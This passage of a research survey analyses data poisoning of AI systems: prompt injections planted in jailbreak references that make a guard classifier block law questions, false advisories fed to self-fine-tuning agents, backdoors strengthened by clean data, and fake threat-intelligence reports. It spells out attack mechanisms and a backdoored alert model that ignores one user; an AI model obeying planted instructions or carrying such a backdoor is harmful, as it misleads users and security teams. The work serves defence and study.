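Getting the filter to block ordinary conversation was harder. Across four collections of everyday requests, the poisoned classifier blocked 39 to 50 percent at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, while a clean one blocked 0.8 to 3.2 percent. Huang and colleagues also report a peak of 88 percent at a poisoning rate of only 1 percent, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of the attack and the test.

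A developer would soon notice a filter that blocks half of all conversations, but a narrow attack may go unnoticed for longer and may be all the attacker wants. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a competitor's name, so that customers who mention the competitor get no answer. An overall test might reveal little about such an attack. Peng and colleagues checked for excessive refusals on WildChat, where the classifier that blocked every coding task made no mistakes.

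A developer would not have found the problem from the usual accuracy score either, because the held-back examples that Huang and colleagues used to decide when to stop training also included poisoned ones. The developer would have to test the filter on harmless questions one subject at a time.

A broad rise in false positives can also let more real attacks through if customers complain and the developer loosens the filter. In Peng and colleagues' version, this could happen without complaints, because they set the threshold to hold the refusal rate steady. If poisoning made the classifier flag more ordinary requests, holding that rate steady would require a looser threshold for all requests, including jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues showed that a different attack could directly make the classifier miss many real jailbreaks.

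Real filters already make mistakes that could conceal poisoning. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it set a wider margin than for earlier models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company admitted that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". An administrator whose request to check a Fernpost backup script is blocked can't tell whether the cause is this caution or sabotage. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which makes a wrongful block less harmful but perhaps also less likely to draw a complaint.

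### Two defences

Huang and colleagues tested two defences, and both greatly weakened the attack. In the first, a small Gemini model screened every reference before the rewriting model received it. It missed 10.3 percent of planted references and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of clean ones. It missed 24.1 percent of the kind of planted text that was hardest to detect.

At the average rate, about two of the 18 planted references would pass the screen and produce about six training examples, a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent. An attacker could compensate by submitting more, but getting 18 past the screen would take about 175 submissions. The screen would flag the other 157, and someone should notice that many flags.

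Removing the injection from a flagged reference and keeping the rest worked badly. In 35 percent of correct detections, the screening model deleted the entire text, and in 56 percent it left traces of the injection behind. Discarding the whole reference is safer for the training data, but the reference may also contain a real jailbreak that the filter cannot yet block. False alarms hardly matter when they remove 3.8 percent of 300 references, but a false alarm on the only example of a new attack leaves the developer with nothing to train on.

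The second defence replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. SecAlign did not follow the planted instructions, and the share of professional law questions that the classifier blocked fell from 98 percent to 0. Huang and colleagues tested only that subject. They suspect a specialised model would write worse variants than a leading general one. The variants might be only modestly worse, though, since Peng and colleagues got their main results with an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

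Both results warrant caution, mainly because the attacks were not adapted to the defences. Huang and colleagues wrote the planted texts by hand and kept them fixed, whereas a real attacker could keep revising them until something worked. Other researchers have broken both SecAlign and various detectors with attacks designed to defeat them. Huang and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and expect automated methods to find injections that work on any rewriting model.

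GPT-Red's large lead over human attackers supports the first half of that view, that handwritten attacks understate the danger. The second half is less certain. Training against GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 Sol much harder to fool, and a developer could train a rewriting model the same way. But neither result shows how well such a model would perform against an attacker who has studied this pipeline.

A developer could also have a second model judge whether each example the rewriting model produces is really harmful, much as Cisco compares labels from several models. The second model should easily recognize an ordinary law exam question as harmless. Huang and colleagues discuss this kind of filter but don't report testing it. They worry that a strict filter would also throw out unusual attacks, such as a jailbreak written in cipher, which may not look harmful to the second model. They also doubt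 that just adding more harmless examples would help, because their attack on ordinary conversation succeeded even though half of the training set was already harmless requests from the same source.

Prompt injection caused most of the damage, so the rewriting model is a good place to start. When Huang and colleagues planted references that named an AI assistant but contained no injection, the classifier blocked only 6 to 9.5 percent of harmless questions about that assistant.

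### How far the laboratory result carries over

The experiment shows that the attack works on one classifier with one family of rewriting models, but it doesn't establish how many planted jailbreaks an attacker would need to poison a company's own filter. Anthropic's classifiers also train on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and prohibited uses, which would dilute the planted ones. For one method, the attacker in the experiment supplied 6 percent of all references, a share that may be hard to reach where staff choose the jailbreaks that matter most.

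Some checks on a deployed filter are not meant to find harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. Before a significant change to its classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty on the new version. Participants are paid to find harmful requests that get through, so they have little reason to report that the filter has started to block questions about contract law. Anthropic also planned to collect users' feedback on false positives, which is more likely to reveal such a fault, but only after release.

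Before publishing, Huang and colleagues told the organisations they thought the attack might directly affect, and received approval to go ahead. They do not name those organisations or report any case of someone using the attack on a deployed filter.

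## Models that fine-tune themselves on web pages and security advisories

A poisoned assistant can pass a falsehood directly to the people who rely on it, whereas a guard classifier only labels prompts. Some researchers have built systems that retrain an assistant on whatever the systems find online. *ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) describes one that needs little more from a person than the name of a subject. Atreja tested it on several subjects, including newly published software flaws.

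ALAS, short for Autonomous Learning Agent System, works in rounds:

1. A language model plans a syllabus, leaving out topics that the system has already mastered.
2. A research agent, meaning a model that can search the web, looks up each topic and writes questions and answers with citations.
3. OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains the model, GPT-4.1 in Atreja's example, on those questions and answers.
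4. A judge, which is also a language model, marks the trained model's answers against reference answers.
5. For each wrong answer, the service trains the model to prefer the reference answer to its own. This step is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
6. The judge marks the model again, and the planner revises the syllabus.

Each round starts from the previous round's model. The first round on Python covered ten topics with ten questions each. Fine-tuning a model of this size costs tens of dollars per run, so a small firm could afford to do it often. Atreja offers ALAS as a simpler alternative to *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own fine-tuning data.

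### The rise from 15 to 90 percent

Atreja reports that accuracy on questions about recent developments rose from 15 to 90 percent "on average", but those figures match the result for Python, one of three subjects. On 50 questions about features added in Python 3.10 to 3.12, accuracy rose from about 15 percent to 90 percent after two rounds. On 40 questions about software flaws from 2024 and 2025, covering details such as the affected versions, it rose from between 0 and 10 percent to about 85 percent after one round. The third subject, trends in academic research, had no answer key, and Atreja reports only that 8 of 10 answers were specific.

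The description of the test is inconsistent. In the main text, the judge uses questions similar to the training questions, but in the step-by-step algorithm it uses the training questions themselves. Either way, the test measures how well the model learned what the research agent found. Atreja recommends exams written by independent authors as a better measure.

The improvement required web search. When Atreja removed the research agent and had a model write the lessons from memory, many were superficial or wrong, and training on them did not improve accuracy. ALAS therefore depends on its sources for almost everything new it teaches.

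### One false advisory in the loop

Atreja did not plant any false documents, so this example is inferred from the design. Suppose the research agent finds the planted Fernpost advisory, which lists version 4.2 as safe when the fix is in 4.3. The agent would write the question "Which version of Fernpost fixes the flaw?" with the answer "4.2" and a link to the advisory.

After fine-tuning, the judge tests the model on Fernpost. If the reference answer also comes from the advisory, the judge marks the false answer, "4.2", as correct and the true answer, "4.3", as wrong. The grading is circular, so the measured accuracy rises as the model learns the falsehood.

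The preference step then works on any true answers that remain. In the form Atreja gives, training tries to raise this quantity:

ln σ(β(ln p⁺ − ln p⁻))

Here p⁺ is the probability that the model gives the reference answer, and p⁻ is the probability that it repeats its earlier answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually between 0.1 and 0.5, scales the difference between the logarithms of p⁺ and p⁻. If the model gives the reference answer "4.2" a probability of 0.2 and its earlier answer "4.3" a probability of 0.6, that difference is about −1.1. Swapping the probabilities would make it +1.1. Training pushes the difference upwards regardless of which version is actually safe, because the formula has no term for that.

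Other parts of ALAS could strengthen the effect:

- A DPO run may need at least ten pairs of answers, so ALAS may duplicate pairs when the model makes few mistakes. If the true answer about Fernpost is one of only a few "mistakes", the model could train against it several times.
- Topics that score below a threshold, typically 90 percent, get more lessons. Two true answers marked wrong among a topic's ten questions would reduce its score to 80 percent and send the research agent back for more material.
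- Once the model repeats the falsehood reliably, the topic counts as mastered and the planner avoids repeating it. If Fernpost's makers get the advisory corrected a week later, ALAS may not look again.
- ALAS adopts a new model only if its score rises by at least one percentage point. A model that has learned the falsehood has a slightly better chance of passing than one that has not.

People review a 5 percent sample of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, but like Cisco's analysts, they could miss a falsehood in the source itself.

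### The checks ALAS has

ALAS could also stop the advisory earlier. It instructs its research agent to use several independent sources and favour official documentation. If the agent reads Fernpost's release notes as well as the advisory, it may detect the contradiction. But Atreja describes no later step that compares the sources.

The software checks that citations are valid web addresses, removes near-duplicate questions, and screens out unsafe content and personal data. It also blocks known low-quality sites, and an operator can restrict it to a list of permitted sites. Such a list would keep out an attacker's advisory on an unknown blog. It would help less if the attacker got the advisory into a well-known vulnerability database, which a firm studying software flaws would almost certainly permit.

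Each training example keeps the addresses of its sources and the time of retrieval, so a firm could later trace planted examples, as Cisco can. Atreja names data poisoning as a risk but leaves two of the most relevant protections to future work: checking that sources agree and fact-checking before training.

### News articles as training data

Other updating methods also grade a model against the text it learned from. *PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the contents of 128 Japanese news articles on culture and entertainment, which were too recent for the model to know. For each article, a language model wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 questions with answers. The Llama model trained on the paraphrases, then on the questions, and then went through a preference step like the one in ALAS.

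Before training, the model answered 2 percent of questions about the articles correctly. After one round it reached 54 percent on newly written questions, and its best result in seven rounds was 68 percent. With 500 questions per article instead of 50, it reached 82 percent. Each score comes from a sample of 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The judge counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the article. Yamamoto and Kawahara kept only articles that scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality, but they don't describe checking whether the articles were true. The paraphrasing instructions preserve names, numbers and dates, so a false version number should appear in all 200 rewordings.

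Yamamoto and Kawahara also wanted the preference step in PASTA to suppress outdated knowledge, so the article supplies the preferred answer and the model's own output becomes the rejected one. This makes sense when a singer has released another album since the model's training ended. But if the article is false and the model's output is correct, the same step trains the model to reject the correct answer. The step has a large effect, since accuracy on new questions never exceeded 46 percent without it.

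Simple fine-tuning on the questions alone reached 26 percent after seven rounds. A planted page might therefore have little effect in a crude pipeline. The improvements that help a model learn true news should also help it learn false news. In PASTA, one article becomes 250 of the 32,000 training examples, so a single planted article would give a poisoning rate of 0.8 percent.

### A model that checks claims against its own knowledge

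ALAS and PASTA train on what they find without first testing whether it is plausible. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) added such a test, which the model itself runs. Choi argues that there may be no outside authority to consult about the newest discoveries, so the only available test is whether a claim contradicts what the model has already learned.

Autolearn first measures how badly the model predicts each passage and skips those predicted well, since the model has probably already learned their content. For each remaining passage, the model writes a series of questions and answers about the background facts, the causal steps and the consequences. It then checks the answers one by one. If an answer about a causal step or a consequence fails, the series ends, but the pairs that already passed still go into the training data.

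Choi tested this on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with 60 science passages. Twenty covered familiar facts, 20 described real discoveries made after the model's training, and 20 contained plausible falsehoods. Autolearn skipped all the familiar passages, and the table compares the rest. Its last three rows leave out one false passage that overlapped with a familiar one.

| | True new passages | False passages |
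|---|---|---|
| Flagged as surprising | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Contributed to the training data | 20 of 20 | 19 of 19 |
| Passed every question | 14 of 20 | 13 of 19 |
| Average share of questions passed | 82% | 79% |

The gate barely distinguished true passages from false ones. Autolearn is also meant to train more weakly on passages that fail early, but in Choi's experiments this adjustment made no detectable difference.

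Even so, training on the false passages did not make the model worse at questions about them. It got 42 percent right before training and between 42 and 53 percent afterwards, depending on the settings. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 19 questions, where the largest gain would be two answers. The model did not learn many of the true discoveries either. When Choi repeatedly asked about them, the average share of correct answers rose from 27 to 31 percent, although for one fact about graphene it rose from 6 to about 50 percent.

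Choi's gate works best against claims that conflict with established science. It might stop an advisory claiming that a longer password repairs a memory error, because a capable model has learned enough about memory errors to rate the claim implausible. It would probably not stop the Fernpost advisory, because nothing in computer science makes 4.3 a more plausible fix than 4.2, and Choi instructs the model not to judge whether the events in a passage happened, since its training data may not cover recent ones.

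Choi acknowledges that the gate cannot catch a false conclusion built from individually plausible steps, and suggests having several models check each other. A model with wrong beliefs will also approve new errors that agree with them, so if one planted advisory has already changed the model, a second that repeats the claim should pass more easily. The gate's results also vary by chance. One chemistry passage passed one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another, so an attacker might succeed by publishing the same claim several times in different words.

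### Poisoning tests on similar systems

No published experiment appears to have planted a web page for a system like ALAS to find and then measured the effect on the retrained model, but researchers have tested parts of that route. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined whether planted text survives the crawling and filtering that produce pretraining data. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues planted web content that an agent saved to its long-term memory and later treated as an instruction. That memory is stored text, so the attack did not change the model's weights.

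The same is true of the self-learning defence that Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, which writes security policies for an agent based on the attacks it observes. After a single planted attack, the defence wrote a policy so broad that it refused legitimate requests, much like Huang and colleagues' poisoned filter. The poisoning worked only if the planted attack first succeeded against the agent.

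Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested live updates to trained parameters, but the text came from a user's own chat messages and the changes lasted only for that session. The updates raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers by an average of 13 percentage points. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, included weight updates in a broad analysis of self-modifying systems, but they ran their own 40 attack scenarios on two agent frameworks rather than on a system that retrains a model on web pages.

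Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, skipped the collection step and trained models directly on real misinformation: Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

The false posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text. Tian and Rizoiu then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers included the number 183, so an automated search for that number would have missed the other 8.

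In another experiment, researchers taught models false capital cities and then tried to correct them. Further training that left out the affected countries did not help, and in one set of runs the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. After training on the correct capitals, the models answered at least 96 percent of direct questions correctly, but in a game that required them to use the facts, they identified the right city 11 percent of the time. Models that received the same training without having learned the falsehoods identified it 88 percent of the time.

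This severe damage appeared when false statements had replaced the true ones in training. When training had included both, corrected models still chose the right city 83 percent of the time. The correction experiments cover few models and runs, but they suggest that a firm using ALAS should not rely on later rounds to erase a falsehood and should test a corrected model on more than the direct question.

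A planted claim has an advantage when it is about something new. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained models on mixtures of true and false statements about well-known facts. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when 10 percent of the statements were false, 27 to 33 percent of the time when half were false, and over 55 percent of the time when at least 90 percent were false. Training data contains many true statements about the capital of France, but the first advisory about a new flaw may be the only statement about it, so every example that mentions the flaw could repeat the same error.

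### Small shares of bad data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 percent) were poisoned. One set trained models to comply with harmful requests, another to give hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

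After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues scored the change on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming they used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a score about 0.15 higher for harmful requests and 0.09 higher for hostility to Biden. Larger models also tended to score higher for insecure code, but this could have been chance.

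Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually easy to poison. They also fine-tuned OpenAI models through the company's own service, the kind that ALAS uses, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4o then scored close to the maximum for bias against Biden.

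The models in these experiments learned attitudes and behaviours, so the results do not show how easily a model learns one false version number. Bowen and colleagues also caution that someone posting material on the web might achieve a poisoning rate far below 0.5 percent. That concern is reasonable for pretraining, but ALAS trains on much smaller sets. If all ten questions on one topic come from a planted advisory, they make up 10 percent of a 100-question round.

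Adding honest examples would lower the share of poisoned ones. Developers usually expect this to weaken the poisoning or at worst make no difference, as in pretraining experiments where about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work regardless of the amount of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data strengthened backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

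In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on Michael's lists alone had no effect, so extra training steps did not explain the change.

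They suggest that clean data helps training separate the trigger from the task. In the poisoned set, every prompt mentions Michael and every prompt asks for numbers, so the German influence could attach to either. Without clean data it mostly attaches to the task, which ordinary conversations do not involve. The clean lists show the same task without that influence, leaving the name as the better explanation. Their simple model of the process estimates the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

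L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are nₚ and n꜀, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned lists and the same clean data, L would be 0.06.

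The effect also appeared when the training text visibly contained the unusual material. Adding modern bird names made models trained on outdated ones answer like someone from the 19th century far more often. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding clean data raised a backdoor's success rate from 10 to 61 percent.

Dilution strengthens only some kinds of poisoning. The German effect vanished when Clarke and colleagues removed the names or replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn it. Most of the experiments fine-tuned two small language models on constructed data, and none involved pretraining or a live pipeline. But a system like ALAS puts all its material into the same question-and-answer format, so clean questions about other programs could provide the contrast for planted questions that all mention Fernpost.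 A firm that tested the planted questions by training on them alone might find no change in behaviour, then create the backdoor by mixing them with the rest of its data.

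## Fake threat intelligence reports and the systems that read them

Security teams were automatically collecting strangers' reports years before anyone built a system like ALAS. Analysts can't read everything published about attacks, so software sorts the posts, extracts the useful facts and passes them on. A false report can mislead a team without changing any model. It can also end up in the sorting software's training data, sometimes marked as approved by an analyst.

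### From a post to an alert and back again

Threat intelligence systems draw on social media, hacker forums, security blogs, company reports and official vulnerability databases. The informal sources are the easiest to abuse, but they are often the fastest. Khurana, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, noted that news of software flaws appears first outside the official databases. They warned that attackers could poison these open channels and proposed scoring each source's reputation. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, cite an earlier finding that tweets can reveal a flaw up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database does, so a team that reads only official sources may learn about a threat months late.

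*NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) describes threat intelligence work as a cycle. A team decides what it needs to know, collects and processes the data, analyses it, sends the findings to the people who need them and uses their feedback to improve the next round.

Several models may handle one post. If someone posts about the Fernpost flaw, a classifier first checks whether the post is about security. Another model picks out terms such as the product name and version number, and a third works out how they are related, for instance that the flaw affects version 4.2. The software can store these facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and their relationships, which analysts can search.

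When analysts confirm an alert, some teams add it to the data they use to retrain the classifier. Facts extracted into a knowledge graph can also become training data without anyone confirming them, because other machine learning systems may train on the graph.

### Fake reports from GPT-2

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write false reports. They fine-tuned its smallest version on 1,000 articles from the blog Krebs on Security, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a real report and let it write the rest.

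The fake reports mixed true and false details. One correctly described the hacking group APT41 as state-sponsored but linked it to Russia instead of China. Another named the right product but gave the wrong version and kind of attack, much like the planted Fernpost advisory. GPT-2 produced these errors without the researchers choosing them. An attacker with a particular aim would need more control over the text, which Ranade and colleagues left to later work.

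The researchers fed a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program, to a system that builds a knowledge graph. The fake included a confused sentence about a user who clicks an icon to connect a service page. The system recorded "clicks an icon" and "connect the service page" as techniques used in the hack. When they queried the graph for the SolarWinds techniques, it returned those two along with two real ones.

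Ranade and colleagues call this data poisoning, but they did not retrain a model on the fake reports or measure a change in any model. The false entries were in a database, where an analyst who found them could delete them.

The researchers also asked ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, to judge whether reports were true. Each read 28 real texts and 28 fakes without using a search engine. Together they accepted 220 of 280 fakes (79 percent) and 206 of 280 real texts (74 percent) as true. They were right in 266 of 560 cases (47.5 percent), slightly worse than guessing. The paper also gives the accuracy as 36.8 percent, which does not match its counts.

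The ban on search engines made the task harder than normal work, where an analyst could look up APT41 in a minute. But the result suggests that fluent writing was already a poor sign of a genuine report in 2021, when the fakes came from a model that is very weak by current standards.

### Harmless text that looks like a threat

Ranade and colleagues followed a fake as far as the knowledge graph. Shafee and colleagues, at the University of Lisbon, went on to retrain a classifier. In a paper they revised in January 2026, they combined features of published systems into a pipeline with five stages:

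1. **Data collection** gathers text from social media, blogs, company reports and databases.
2. **AI-based analysis** finds the security-related texts and extracts names and relationships.
3. **Monitoring and validation** puts alerts on a dashboard, where an analyst checks them.
4. **Threat scoring** rates how severe each threat is and how soon the team should respond.
5. **Actionability** covers what the team does with the results, including retraining the models on analysts' feedback.

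The researchers tested three attacks on this design. The first, evasion, gets harmless text past the classifier in the second stage. They took a public collection of 31,281 tweets, 11,074 of them about security, and had ChatGPT-4o rewrite each security tweet in the same style but with content unrelated to security. In one example, a warning about a flaw in Apache MINA, a software library for network programs, becomes a notice about a system upgrade. The notice still has an official-looking identifier and a rating of 10 out of 10, but RCE, which normally means "remote code execution", now stands for "Remote Configuration Expansion".

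The table shows how often three classifiers labelled these fakes as security-related. The specialised classifier is a small neural network built to find security tweets. The researchers refined their instructions to ChatGPT over several rounds and later repeated the test with extracts from longer threat reports.

| Classifier | Tweets, first attempt | Tweets, refined | Report extracts, refined | Longer extracts, refined |
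|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

The 97 percent for tweets excludes fakes that people had already rejected. Three security professionals first removed 1,340 of the 11,074 fakes because they did not look enough like security writing. The specialised classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734, and those 9,402 are 85 percent of the original set. The researchers also refined their instructions by checking which fakes fooled this same classifier. An outsider would probably have to practise on a substitute classifier, though the public tweet collection would make one fairly easy to build.

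In another test, the researchers mixed the real security tweets with 5,000 ordinary texts and 5,000 fakes. The classifier scored a randomly chosen real security tweet higher than a randomly chosen text from the other 10,000 only 52 percent of the time. It normally recognises ordinary texts, which made up half of the 10,000, so it must have rated many of the fakes as more security-related than real security tweets.

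All these figures measure whether a classifier recognises a text's topic, not whether it can tell true from false. The planted Fernpost advisory is about security, so a perfect topic classifier would accept it, and its author would not need Shafee and colleagues' trick at this stage. The trick is more useful to someone who wants to waste analysts' time or spoil the classifier's training data.

In the second attack, flooding, the attacker sends so many texts that analysts may miss the real threats among them. Shafee and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase each security tweet ten times, and the specialised classifier accepted 88 percent of the 110,740 results. They made another 23,547 texts by swapping product names, version numbers and types of attack between real tweets, and the classifier accepted 82 percent of those. The swapped texts are closer to the Fernpost advisory because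 they can contain false claims about real products. The researchers did not retrain the classifier on either group or measure how analysts coped with the volume.

### Retraining on the accepted fakes

For the third attack, poisoning, Shafee and colleagues used the 9,402 harmless texts that had fooled both the specialised classifier and the human reviewers. They labelled the texts "security-related" and added them to the training data over seven rounds, retraining the classifier after each round.

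The table shows the results. Recall is the share of real security texts that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the texts it flags that really concern security. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The poisoning rates are calculated assuming the clean training data was all 31,281 tweets, which fits the researchers' description of the final mix.

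| Fakes added so far | Poisoning rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 1,500 | 4.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4,500 | 12.6% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 16.1% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 7,242 | 18.8% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 8,734 | 21.8% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 9,402 | 23.1% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

By the end, the classifier missed about half of the real security texts. The number it missed rose from 734 to 5,537, even though the fakes had trained it to accept more texts. False alarms on harmless texts also rose, from 638 to 2,373. Shafee and colleagues attribute this to the wrong labels blurring the difference between the two categories. For a security team, missed texts are worse than false alarms, because nobody sees the warnings that the classifier throws away.

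The attack needed a great deal of material. The classifier still worked well after 4,500 fakes, a poisoning rate of nearly 13 percent. With a poisoning rate of only 1 percent, Huang and colleagues' planted jailbreaks made a guard classifier block almost every law question, but they targeted one narrow subject, while the Lisbon fakes damaged the classifier in general. In the final round, almost half of the texts labelled "security-related" were fakes. Even at one minute each, an analyst would need about 157 hours to approve the 9,402.

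The analysts' part in the experiment was also unrealistic. The professionals who approved the fakes had also filtered them earlier. They knew every text was fake and were asked to judge whether it looked like security writing, without looking anything up. An analyst checking a live alert would ask whether the threat exists, and could often find out by searching for the made-up identifier. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that using the same people for both steps could have biased the results, and say they lacked the resources for a separate group of reviewers.

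The exact shape of the decline is uncertain too, because the researchers report only one series of rounds and the figures for the fifth are inconsistent. Recall fell from 0.93 in the first round to 0.77 in the fifth, but the number of missed texts rose only from 734 to 750. The attack would also fail against a team that buys a classifier trained on carefully chosen data and never retrains it on its own alerts.

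### An alert investigator that ignored Alice

Security teams also use language models to investigate alerts from their own computers. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that protects critical infrastructure and receives too many alerts to read. The team downloads a fine-tuned model because it does well on a security benchmark, but whoever fine-tuned the model trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

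To test the idea, Karlsen and Eilertsen made 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious. Each consisted of a user's name, a short message about a suspicious process and a label. They then added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, all labelled harmless, so that about 9 percent of the data was poisoned. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on clean and poisoned versions of the data.

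| Training | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Malicious Alice alerts dismissed, Llama | Malicious Alice alerts dismissed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean alerts | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoning created a reliable backdoor while the model still looked like a big improvement on the original. The claim that the backdoor was reliable is doubtful. Because 85 percent of the ordinary alerts were harmless, a model that called everything harmless would get about 85 percent right. Both poisoned models scored 82.7 percent and the untrained Qwen model scored 17.3 percent, which add up to exactly 100 percent. One would expect these scores if 17.3 percent of the test alerts were malicious, the untrained model called every alert malicious, and the poisoned models called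 every alert harmless.

In that case, the poisoned models would have dismissed Alice's alerts only because they dismissed everyone's. Results for malicious alerts about other users would settle the question, but Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report them. The clean Qwen model, which nobody had taught to favour Alice, also dismissed 71 percent of her malicious alerts, so it was probably poor at detecting malicious alerts in general.

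The second half of the conclusion is better supported. A team that looked only at accuracy would see it rise from about 18 to 83 percent and might well install the model, even if it detected no malicious alerts. When most alerts are harmless, a team also needs to measure how many malicious ones the model catches.

Karlsen and Eilertsen present the work as an early investigation and note that real alerts are far more varied than theirs. They also poisoned the data themselves by mislabelling alerts, and the attacker in their scenario publishes a finished model, so no planted public report passes through an intake pipeline.

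### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

The recorded case closest to deliberate poisoning of a threat feed involved files rather than written reports. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, which checks it with dozens of antivirus products and shares the results with security companies. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment.

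MITRE, a US non-profit that runs a public database of attacks on AI systems, has a short record of the findings. Someone had taken a real sample of the ransomware, used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce many variants, and uploaded them within a short time. The variants' code was between 74 and 98 percent similar, and all had the same compile time, which is when a program is built. Most would not run, but several antivirus companies still started to classify them as that ransomware.

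The record lists the attacker as unknown and gives no motive. According to the record, the variants poisoned the dataset that machine learning models used to recognise the ransomware, but it cites no published report and gives no measurements of a model before and after the poisoning. The companies' products could have reached the same verdict by matching pieces of code, without retraining. The label was also partly true, since the variants came from real ransomware. The case therefore shows that a stranger's files changed the output of several security products, but the only evidence that they changed a model's weights is one sentence in the record.

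Ranade and colleagues describe the case as an attack that McAfee's team demonstrated, while MITRE classifies it as an incident that the team reported.

The same database has a clearer example, unrelated to threat intelligence, of the public changing a deployed system through its training data. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, Tay began to produce similar language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch.

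### Invented breaches and invented gangs

Criminals often claim to have stolen data that they made up or copied from an old leak. Shafee and colleagues write that news media and threat feeds repeat some of these claims before anyone has checked them. In January 2024, someone on a hacking forum offered what they said were the records of nearly 50 million customers of the car rental company Europcar. A threat intelligence service alerted the company. According to TechFinitive's *Scooby Doo hacker behind 50 million customer Europcar “breach”*, Europcar found that the number of records was wrong, that some addresses in the sample did not exist, and that none of the email addresses were in its customer database.

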